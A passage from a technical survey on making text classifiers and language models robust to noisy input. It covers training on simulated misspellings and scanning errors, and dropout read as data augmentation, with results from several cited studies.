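Training on misspellings hardly improved accuracy on text in capitals, even though both kinds of noise break words into unfamiliar tokens. For example, BERT's tokeniser splits "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD", but a lowercase misspelling of "would" does not produce those tokens.

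Training on artificial misspellings barely improved this classifier's accuracy because misspellings did it little harm. When real misspellings replaced 15% of the words, the classifier still identified the purpose of travel requests with 97.4% accuracy, and the training raised this to 97.6%. The same network also labelled the details in each request, such as the name of a city. On this task, the training raised its F1 score on misspelt requests from 86.5 to 94.6.

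That large gain is further evidence that training on artificial misspellings can improve accuracy on real ones. The program that generated them used a keyboard layout and error probabilities estimated from real text, so its misspellings were more likely to be realistic than uniformly random noise.

The stage of training at which misspellings are added also matters. Sengupta and colleagues added them during a further round of BERT's general language training, before it learned the task, and the F1 score for details in travel requests rose by only 0.3 points. This is much less than the gain from adding misspellings during task training, although the comparison is uneven because the earlier stage used a lower level of misspelling, at 5% of the text compared with 20%.

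### Simulated scanning errors

In *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on simulated scanning errors and tested them on real ones. The task was to detect metaphor, personification or parallelism in sentences from Chinese schoolchildren's essays. More than 20 people copied the test sentences by hand. Two commercial programs then transcribed photographs of the copies, producing text with noise rates of 3.4% and 6.1%.

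To simulate such errors in the training text, Xu and colleagues used three methods:

1. Replace, insert or delete tokens with the frequencies found in pairs of correct and scanned texts.
2. Find the tokens that most affect the classifier's prediction, and replace those with tokens that scanning software confuses with them.
3. Train a network on about 40,000 pairs of correct and scanned texts to turn the former into the latter.

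The third method can produce runs of related errors, which are common in real transcriptions, as the Greek papyri also showed. On each pass through the data, the classifier trained on the original sentences and on the noisy copies whose internal vectors differed most from those of the originals.

Xu and colleagues also changed the loss, so that training would keep the predictions for clean and noisy text alike:

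*L* = *α* *L*(task) + (1 − *α*) *D*(*y*(*x*), *y*(*x̃*)).

*L*(task) is the ordinary classification loss, and *D* is the distance between the classifier's outputs for a clean sentence *x* and its noisy copy *x̃*. The setting *α* sets their relative weights. With *α* = 0.75, for example, the ordinary loss has three times the weight of the distance. Minimizing the distance alone would not work well, because a classifier could reduce it to zero by giving every sentence the same output. Using the distance also relies on the noise leaving the sentence's correct label unchanged.

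Averaged over the three tasks, BERT's F1 scores were:

| Training | Clean text | 3.4% scanning errors | 6.1% scanning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.758 |
| With random edits | 0.823 | 0.787 | 0.783 |
| With all simulated scanning errors | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.788 |
| With simulated errors, selection of hard copies and the new loss | 0.837 | 0.816 | 0.814 |

On the noisier transcriptions, the full method scored as high as the original classifier did on clean text. Simple random edits accounted for 0.025 of the total gain of 0.056, and realistic errors added only 0.005. The rest came from selecting difficult copies and changing the loss. Xu and colleagues did not combine those two steps with random edits, so most of the benefit may be possible without an elaborate simulation of scanning errors.

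The score on clean text also rose by 0.024, which suggests that part of the improvement comes from further training in general. The test sets contained few positive examples. Parallelism had only 48, and the full method found 35 of them in the noisier transcriptions, compared with 29 after clean training.

Keeping predictions alike doesn't always help. When Sengupta and colleagues added a similar penalty to their tuned mixture of noise, the average gain in accuracy in classifying the purpose of travel requests fell from 8.3 to 5.9 points, and the gain on requests to the voice assistant stayed at 13.1. A classifier trained on a good mixture of noisy examples may already make similar predictions without the penalty.

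### Fixed, mixed and matched doses

The simplest way to train on noisy text is to use one kind of noise at a fixed rate. The exact rate may matter little within a wide range. Heigold and colleagues trained taggers on German text with 10%, 20% or 30% of the characters replaced, and the three taggers were about equally accurate across the noise levels tested. They were also almost as accurate on clean text as a tagger trained without noise. Adding some noise to the training text made far more difference than raising the rate from 10% to 30%.

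Training on heavy noise can also prepare a network for lighter noise of the same kind. Belinkov and Bisk's network trained on fully scrambled German words scored 33.4 on words with a single swap, almost as high as the 34.8 scored by the network trained on swaps, but the network trained on swaps scored only 2.2 on fully scrambled words. Training on one kind of noise does not prepare a network for other kinds. Noisy training may not always help with light noise either, since Tao and colleagues found losses at rates up to 20%.

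Training on a mixture of errors is safer when a developer cannot predict which errors will occur. The mixture should include deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps, and much of the text should stay clean. Karpukhin and colleagues left 60% of words clean and altered the other 40%, which is about 8 errors per hundred letters if words are five letters long. In their translation experiments, Heigold and colleagues left half of the sentences clean.

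Tuning the share of each kind of noise in the training text can give higher accuracy than using equal shares. In the experiment on requests in capitals, accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower with the equal mixture than with the tuned one, which put half of the training words in capitals. Sengupta and colleagues chose their proportions by testing them on separate validation examples. A developer can do the same if the validation text contains realistic noise.

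Training on noisy text gives the best results when the training noise closely matches the expected noise. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to get a close match. A program called KaziText estimates the frequency of different errors from texts that people have corrected, then introduces errors into clean text at those frequencies. A developer can also raise or lower the total amount of noise.

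The appropriate amount of training noise can vary with the type of text, because error rates differ. In the collections used, errors affected 4.7% of the words in essays by native English-speaking students, 11.5% in one collection of writing by learners of English, 15.6% in Czech web discussions and 22.1% in essays by learners of Czech. These figures include errors in grammar, punctuation and word order, so the rate of spelling errors alone is lower.

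Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types, while Heigold and colleagues found that a mismatch in type can matter more than a mismatch in amount. These conclusions come from different comparisons. Náplava and colleagues took models trained on clean text and tested them on errors typical of different groups of writers, all of which make a broad range of mistakes. Heigold and colleagues trained on one artificial kind of error and tested on another. A developer who already has a realistic mixture of errors can therefore concentrate on the amount, but a model trained only on swapped letters may fail on other errors, however much noise its training text contains.

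Matching the training noise to real errors requires examples of those errors, and a task with little labelled data may not benefit much from noisy training. Náplava and colleagues found noisy training useful for translation, with its large models and training sets, but correcting the text first worked better for tasks with limited data, such as grammatical tagging. Belinkov and Bisk got mixed results from correction when they ran misspelt text through Google's spelling checker before translating it with Google Translate. BLEU rose from 18.6 to 25.0 in German, still far below the 38.7 for clean text, and fell from 12.3 to 11.2 in Czech, where the checker often suggested many possible forms of a word.

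## Dropout as noise added to the training data

A developer can also add noise inside a network without changing the training text. Dropout, a standard training technique, sets a random share of a network's inputs or internal values to zero at each training step. Coulombe cited a textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville for the view that dropout is a form of data augmentation by noise, but he did not use dropout in his own networks. If dropout and character noise have the same effect, a classifier trained with dropout should already have some protection against typos.

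### How dropout works

A developer chooses a dropout rate *d* and the layers of the network to which it applies. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. For every value in those layers, draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is below *d*, set the value to zero.
3. Otherwise, divide the value by 1 − *d*.
4. Compute the loss from the altered values and adjust the network's parameters.

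The division keeps each value's average the same. At a rate of 25%, a value of 3 becomes 4 three times out of four and 0 the rest of the time, so its average is still 3. Dropout uses new random numbers at each step, so the network rarely processes the same version of a text twice. After training, the developer turns dropout off, and the network uses all its values without dividing them.

As with noisy training text, the aim is to reduce overfitting, because the network cannot rely on any one value that dropout keeps removing.

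Word dropout randomly deletes whole words or replaces them with a blank marker. Ordinary dropout can also act on values inside the network that do not correspond to any single word.

### When character noise is word dropout

For one simple kind of classifier, character noise and word dropout are almost the same thing. Take a classifier that has a vocabulary of whole words and ignores any word outside it. Nearly every word that noise damages falls outside the vocabulary, so the classifier loses it. At a noise rate of *p* per character, the rate of word dropout for words of *L* letters is therefore the chance that noise hits such a word at least once:

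*d* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

Character noise removes long words more often than short ones, unlike ordinary word dropout, which removes all words equally often. At 5% character noise, the classifier would lose 14% of three-letter words and 40% of ten-letter words, though these figures are derived rather than measured. In the sentence "This unforgettable film is not dull", it would lose "unforgettable" 49% of the time and "not" 14% of the time.

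Even here, character noise does not exactly match dropout. Some damaged words turn into other words in the vocabulary, as when "not" becomes "now", and the classifier then receives false evidence instead of none. Dropout also scales up the values of the surviving words to make up for the lost ones, dividing them by 1 − *d*, which noise does not do.

The derivation fails for subword models because they split a misspelt word into fragments instead of removing it. The typo may then do less harm than a deletion if the fragments preserve some of the word's meaning, or more harm if they mislead the model.

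The decay curves that Tao and colleagues fitted to sentence-embedding models allow a rough check of which effect is larger. Altering 10% of the characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. According to the curves, deleting 41% of the words would leave the models with 53 to 56% of their clean similarity scores. Altering 10% of the characters actually left them with 51 to 63%, so the two effects seem to roughly cancel at that rate. Altering 20% of the characters damages 67% of the words, and the curves predict that the models would keep 18 to 32% of their clean scores, compared with 35 to 39% if 67% of the words were deleted. Heavy character noise thus seems to harm these models more than deleting the damaged words would.

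### Dropout as a penalty on large weights

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out what dropout does to logistic regression. This classifier adds up a weight for each word in a text and converts the total into a probability. Averaged over all possible deletions, the loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty of approximately

½ × *d*/(1 − *d*) × Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) *x*ᵢⱼ² *w*ⱼ².

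The sum covers every text *i* and every word *j*. Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of the word, *x*ᵢⱼ is its value in the text (such as the number of times it occurs), and *q*ᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to one of the two labels. Like Bishop's result for small noise, the formula is an approximation that ignores higher powers of the noise.

The factor *d*/(1 − *d*) sets the strength of the penalty. It is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 10%, 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%.

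The most common alternative, an L2 penalty or weight decay, adds the square of every weight to the loss, however rare the word. The dropout penalty for a word applies only in texts that contain it, because *x*ᵢⱼ is zero everywhere else. It is also smaller when the classifier is confident, since *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only about 0.05 at 95%. A word such as "superb" can therefore have a large weight with little penalty, because it is rare and usually determines the label when it occurs.

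Combining this formula with the derivation for character noise gives a penalty that depends on word length, *L*. If the developer rescales the surviving words as dropout does, the factor becomes (1 − *p*)^(−*L*) − 1. At 5% character noise (*p* = 0.05), the factor is 0.17 for a three-letter word and 0.67 for a ten-letter word, so the noise discourages reliance on the longer word about four times as strongly.

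Wager and colleagues tested the prediction about rare words by simulating data with 50 useful features, each present in 4% of the examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always present. On test examples that contained useful features, logistic regression was 73% accurate with dropout and 66% with an L2 penalty.

They then compared the two penalties on real texts. The accuracies on three collections of film reviews, in per cent, were:

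| Collection | L2 penalty | Dropout penalty | Dropout penalty with unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 87.1 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| RT | 73.5 | 75.2 | 76.6 |
| IMDB-2k | 80.6 | 81.2 | 80.3 |

The penalty formula does not contain the correct labels, so unlabelled texts can help to estimate it, as they do in the last column. Using them helped on two of the three collections.

Dropout gained between 0.6 and 1.7 points over the L2 penalty. Coulombe's networks gained much more from character noise, but they started without comparable protection against overfitting. The classifiers in the table also never processed a damaged text, because Wager and colleagues added the penalty formula to the loss instead of deleting words. They report similar results with actual dropout.

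This equivalence can also be tested by making the damaged copies. In *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2014) trained classifiers on 2,000 Amazon reviews and made between 1 and 256 copies of each with random words removed. On book reviews, the error fell as the number of copies grew. It was lowest in the limit of infinitely many copies, which they calculated without generating the texts. For a classifier that adds up word weights, dropout on the input is therefore data augmentation with infinitely many copies.

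### Training on thinned documents

Treating dropout as a penalty explains why it reduces overfitting, but not why removing much of a text during training should help a classifier label complete texts. In *Altitude Training*, Wager, Fithian and colleagues (2014) compare dropout to training in thin mountain air before racing at sea level. A classifier that learns to label texts with many words missing should label complete ones easily.

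The argument uses the same arithmetic as the effect of text length on noisy accuracy. Suppose the classifier's total score favours the correct label by 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the classifier is wrong on 0.6% of texts. Deleting half the words at random halves the average but lowers the standard deviation only to 0.71. The ratio of average to standard deviation falls from 2.5 to 1.77, so the error rate rises to 3.9%. Conversely, a classifier that learns to misclassify only 3.9% of halved texts will misclassify only 0.6% of whole ones.

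The theorem turns this into a bound on excess error, which is how much worse the trained classifier is than the best linear classifier for thinned texts. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the excess error on whole texts is at most about

(excess error on thinned texts)^(1/(1 − *d*)) + 1/√*λ*,

where *λ* is the average length of a text in words. At a dropout rate of 50%, the exponent is 2, so an excess error of 10% on thinned texts contributes only 1% on whole ones. The second term shrinks slowly, since a text has to be four times as long to halve it. The bound is therefore of little use for single sentences.

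The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- Each text has a topic, and once the topic is fixed, the words occur independently of one another.
- The evidence for the label is spread over many words.
- There is a limited number of topics, each reasonably common and clearly associated with one label.
- A linear classifier can separate the topics well even in thinned texts.

Real language often breaks the independence assumption, since "not" changes the meaning of the word after it. The assumption that evidence is spread out fails when a review's verdict depends on one word. In both cases, deleting a word may leave a text that no longer supports its label. Wager and colleagues describe dropout as adding the assumption that excerpts from a long document have the same label as the whole. Coulombe's requirement for altered text is another form of this assumption.

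Even when the theorem holds, the best linear classifier for thinned texts may differ from the best one for whole texts. In that case, dropout introduces a systematic error that more training data cannot remove. As the dropout rate approaches 100%, logistic regression with dropout turns into naive Bayes, which learns quickly from few examples but stops improving earlier than ordinary logistic regression.

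In a simulation with texts of about 1,000 words and a moderate number of training examples, the best dropout rate was close to 95%, which left about 50 words per text. On real film reviews, with training sets of up to 1,200, high dropout rates outperformed plain logistic regression when there were few reviews, but lost their advantage as the number grew. On a larger collection, dropout still performed better with all 25,000 training reviews.

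A rate of 95% can be consistent with Wei and Zou's finding that deleting half the words of a sentence did severe harm. Deleting half of an eight-word sentence leaves only four words, while the simulated texts still had 50. A developer who uses word dropout should therefore consider both the share of words deleted and the number left.

### How dropout differs from an ordinary penalty

The approximate penalty formula becomes unreliable when dropout is heavy or the weights are large, as Bishop's does when the noise is large. Helmbold and Long (2015) analysed the exact penalty for logistic regression in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* and found that it behaves quite differently from an L2 penalty.

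The L2 penalty grows without limit as a weight increases. The exact dropout penalty for a single weight, with all the others at zero, never exceeds

*d* × ln 2 × (share of texts that contain the word).

For a word in 1% of texts and a dropout rate of 50%, this limit is only 0.0035, however large the weight becomes. For comparison, a classifier that gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. This confirms that dropout hardly penalises rare words. The limit grows in proportion to *d*, so raising the rate from 50% to 90% multiplies it by 1.8, whereas the factor in the approximate formula grows ninefold.

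When a text contains several words, the penalty depends on whether they favour the same label. If two words have large weights for opposite labels, deleting either one can reverse the decision, and the penalty grows without limit as both weights increase. If they favour the same label, the penalty stays bounded. Raising the smaller of the two weights can even lower the penalty, because each word can then support the label when the other is missing.

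Helmbold and Long constructed artificial datasets to show that neither dropout nor an L2 penalty is always better. On one dataset, dropout produces a perfect classifier, while a moderate L2 penalty produces one that misclassifies at least one example in seven. In another, one feature is right 90% of the time, and among the other features, those favouring the correct label always outnumber the rest by exactly one. A weak L2 penalty produces a classifier that follows this majority and is always right. With more than 125 features and a dropout rate of 50%, dropout produces a classifier that is wrong at least 10% of the time. Random deletions often overturn a majority of one, so training with dropout puts too much weight on the single feature that is usually right.

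Researchers often recommend dropout because it stops a network from depending on particular combinations of features. The voting example shows that dropout can also make a classifier depend more on a single strong feature. If that feature is a word, one typo in it could cause an error.

### Dropout inside deep networks

These results concern classifiers that add up word weights. In a deep network, dropout usually acts on internal values, and it is less clear what change to the input would have the same effect.

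In *Dropout as Data Augmentation* (2015), Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues looked for such changes using networks that classify images. They applied dropout to a network and recorded the resulting internal values. They then adjusted the pixels of the original image step by step until the same network, without dropout, produced nearly the same values. The altered images looked distorted but were still recognisable.

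They then trained networks without dropout, alternating passes through the original and altered images. On handwritten digits, these networks were about as accurate as networks trained with dropout, and on small colour photographs they were slightly more accurate.

However, the networks had only two hidden layers. Bouthillier and colleagues argue mathematically that in a larger network, a single altered image is unlikely to reproduce the effect of dropout on every layer, so each layer would need a different one. Text is harder still because, while pixels can change by any amount, a slightly altered word vector usually corresponds to no actual word, so there may be no misspelling that has the same effect as dropout.

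They also tried drawing each example's dropout rate at random between zero and a maximum, so that some examples got light noise and others heavy. This improved accuracy over a fixed rate without extra computation.

For text, the best-known comparison comes from *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021), which used dropout to train a sentence-embedding model. They ran each sentence through BERT twice, and dropout set different random values to zero each time, giving two slightly different vectors. Training made these vectors more similar to each other and less similar to those of other sentences. Gao and colleagues describe the dropout as a minimal form of data augmentation because the sentence itself stays the same.

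They compared this with altering the words of the second copy as well. The scores are rank correlations with human ratings of sentence similarity, multiplied by 100:

| Change to the text, in addition to dropout | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5 |
| One word replaced with a synonym | 77.4 |
| One word deleted | 75.9 |
| 10% of words deleted | 75.9 |
| 20% of words deleted | 72.2 |
| 30% of words deleted | 68.2 |

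Deleting even one word lowered the score by 6.6 points. A missing word can change what a sentence means, and training then treats the two meanings as the same. Deletion should harm topic or sentiment classifiers less, because a sentence often keeps its label when it loses a word. The ranking of these methods may therefore differ for classification.

The dropout rate mattered too:

| Dropout rate | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 50% |
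|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 71.1 | 72.6 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 81.4 | 80.5 | 71.0 |

Scores were lower when the dropout rate was too low or too high, and a rate of 50% did no better than no dropout. The best rate is also the one used in BERT's original training, so it may have worked best partly because the model was already trained with it. When both copies of a sentence had the same values set to zero, the score fell to 43.6. The two vectors were then identical, so the model could learn nothing from comparing them.

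### Does dropout protect against missing words?

If dropout works like noise in the training text, it should make a classifier more robust to noise in the test text. Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, tested this with a convolutional network that reads whole words. They trained it on clean text with and without dropout on its last hidden layer, then replaced up to 30% of the words in the test texts with a blank marker. The markers stood in for typos, abbreviations and other words that the network would not know. If words have five letters, 30% missing words correspond to about 7% character noise. The accuracies, in per cent, with a dropout rate of 50%, were:

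| Test texts | Clean, no dropout | Clean, dropout | 30% of words missing, no dropout | 30% of words missing, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 80.5 | 80.3 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Film reviews, second collection | 84.1 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| Product reviews | 83.2 | 83.2 | 77.9 | 79.3 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.8 | 89.9 |

Without dropout, the missing words lowered the network's score by an average of 4.7 points. Dropout recovered about half a point of this on average, mostly on product reviews. Other dropout rates gave similar results. Li and colleagues also tried penalising the network directly when small changes to its internal values had a large effect on the loss, an idea close to Bishop's. This did slightly better than dropout, but its largest gain at the highest noise level was only 1.7 points.

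Dropout helped more when the training and test texts were of different types. It raised accuracy from 67.5% to about 71% for a network trained on film reviews and tested on product reviews, and from 61% to about 62% in the opposite direction. Dropout probably made the network less dependent on words specific to one kind of review, which seems to be a separate benefit from coping with missing words.

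Chen and colleagues got a more favourable result for support vector machines, but on images of handwritten digits. They trained the classifiers on complete images and tested them on images with a random share of the pixels set to zero. Classifiers trained with dropout were more accurate than standard ones when more than 10% of the pixels were missing, and their advantage was greatest when more than half were missing.

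The two experiments applied dropout in different places. Chen and colleagues applied it to the pixels and chose the dropout rate using validation images with the same share of missing pixels as the test images. Their training noise therefore matched the test noise in kind and amount. Li and colleagues applied dropout to their network's internal values, while their test noise removed words. As with character noise, protection seems to depend on a close match between training noise and test noise.

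A theoretical result supports this. *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet and Kang, 2020) proves that, for logistic regression and related models, dropout is the best defence against an opponent who can multiply each feature by a random amount. The opponent's most damaging strategy is to delete features at random, as dropout does in training. But multiplication can only weaken or strengthen words already in the text, because the feature for an absent word is zero and stays zero. A typo can introduce new tokens, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

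### Dropout and typos

None of these studies tested standard dropout on misspelt text, but BERT provides some indirect evidence. It was originally trained with 10% dropout, yet it lost a fifth of its accuracy on film reviews when Tang and colleagues added 40 typos per hundred words. Dropout at that rate does not make a subword model immune to typos, although BERT might have done worse without it.

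Dropout is likely to give little protection against character noise. It removes information, but a typo also adds some, such as the fragments "doct" and "ro" or a different valid word. Dropout inside the network leaves the tokens unchanged, so the network is never trained on the fragments that typos produce. Dropout also treats long and short words alike, does not imitate the clusters of errors found in scanned text, and does not expose the network to unexpected capitals or punctuation.

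Some variants of dropout come closer to character noise. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) applies the idea to the tokeniser by skipping each possible merge in byte-pair encoding with some probability, usually 10%. The network might receive "doctor" as "doct" and "or" in one pass and as a single token in the next. The spelling stays correct, but the network learns to cope with words that split in unusual places, as misspelt words do.

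In machine translation with millions of training sentences, the method usually raised the BLEU score on clean text by about half a point, though by 1.5 points from German to English. On misspelt text, it raised the score by as much as 2 points. This is the most direct evidence that a form of dropout helps with typos, and it comes from the variant that imitates re-segmentation. At high dropout rates, however, the network trained on text split almost into single letters and could not translate normally split text at all.

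Gillick, Brunk and colleagues (2015), in *Multilingual Language Processing From Bytes*, trained a network to label parts of speech and names while replacing a random share of its input bytes with a special "drop" symbol. For English, this is character noise in which every error is a visible gap. They report that this byte dropout improved generalisation beyond what ordinary dropout achieved, perhaps because the network could no longer memorise short local sequences. They compare the method to blurring an image and suggest that people could still understand a sentence with 20% of its characters removed. But a visible gap is easier to handle than a real typo, because it marks where the error is and keeps every other letter in its place.

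Karpukhin and colleagues describe their character noise as "similar in spirit to dropout". Training on it recovered between a fifth and a half of the translation quality lost to heavy misspelling. A developer who expects typos therefore has much better evidence for adding typos to the training text than for relying on dropout.

### Dropout in current language models

Dropout has become less common in the initial training of language models. The original rate in 2012 was 50%, BERT and GPT-2 used 10%, and developers of recent open models such as LLaMA do not report using any (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*). These models usually process each training text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it.

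Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout still helps by training a BERT model and two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with and without dropout in a single pass over the training data. The models trained without dropout were better at predicting text, judging grammar and answering questions. They were only marginally better at natural language inference, the only classification task in the comparison. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training also hurt performance.

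They nevertheless kept dropout on when they trained BERT further on labelled examples, because this stage involves several passes through a smaller dataset. Most text classifiers learn their task this way, so the case against dropout in the initial training does not apply to them.

Noise has also returned to the initial training when text is scarce and a model has to process the same text many times. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on just 75 million tokens, for 100 passes or more. They either replaced some of the input tokens with random ones or hid them behind a mask symbol, and in both cases the model still had to predict the original text. The lowest losses on new text (lower is better) were:

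| Input noise | Lowest loss | Pass at which the model reached it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 5% of tokens replaced | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% of tokens replaced | 3.841 | 28 |
| 15% of tokens masked | 3.910 | 28 |
| 30% of tokens masked | 3.923 | 40 |

Noise delayed overfitting and lowered the loss. A moderate rate worked best, and wrong tokens helped more than masked ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a mask marks where information is missing, whereas the model has to detect a wrong token from context. The same is true of typos, which may be a reason to prefer character noise to word dropout. But Chen and colleagues measured how well the model predicted clean text, not how well it handled errors.

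Part of the gain may also be available without noise. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on 100 million tokens of web text. For a model with 257 million parameters, much stronger weight decay and a better-chosen learning rate and number of passes over the data lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They then added a second loss on randomly masked copies of the text, which is much like training a classifier on clean and noisy text together. This lowered the loss only from 3.347 to 3.317 for their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, and by about 0.006 for the smallest.

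The masked copies helped at every model size, so the noise provided a benefit that weight decay did not. Xu and colleagues estimate that, with training sets of 200 to 400 million tokens, the masked copies improved results about as much as having 1.3 times as much original text. The comparison also suggests that Chen and colleagues, who used weak weight decay, would have gained less from noise if their baseline had been better protected against overfitting.

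Researchers have found similar limits for other forms of dropout. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) reports that randomly skipping the tokeniser's merges, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, helps more when data is scarce. The paper contrasts its 220 million training tokens with an earlier experiment on 1.7 billion, where the method brought no clear gain. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) warns that dropping tokens uniformly from the start can disrupt early training, before the model has learned basic patterns.
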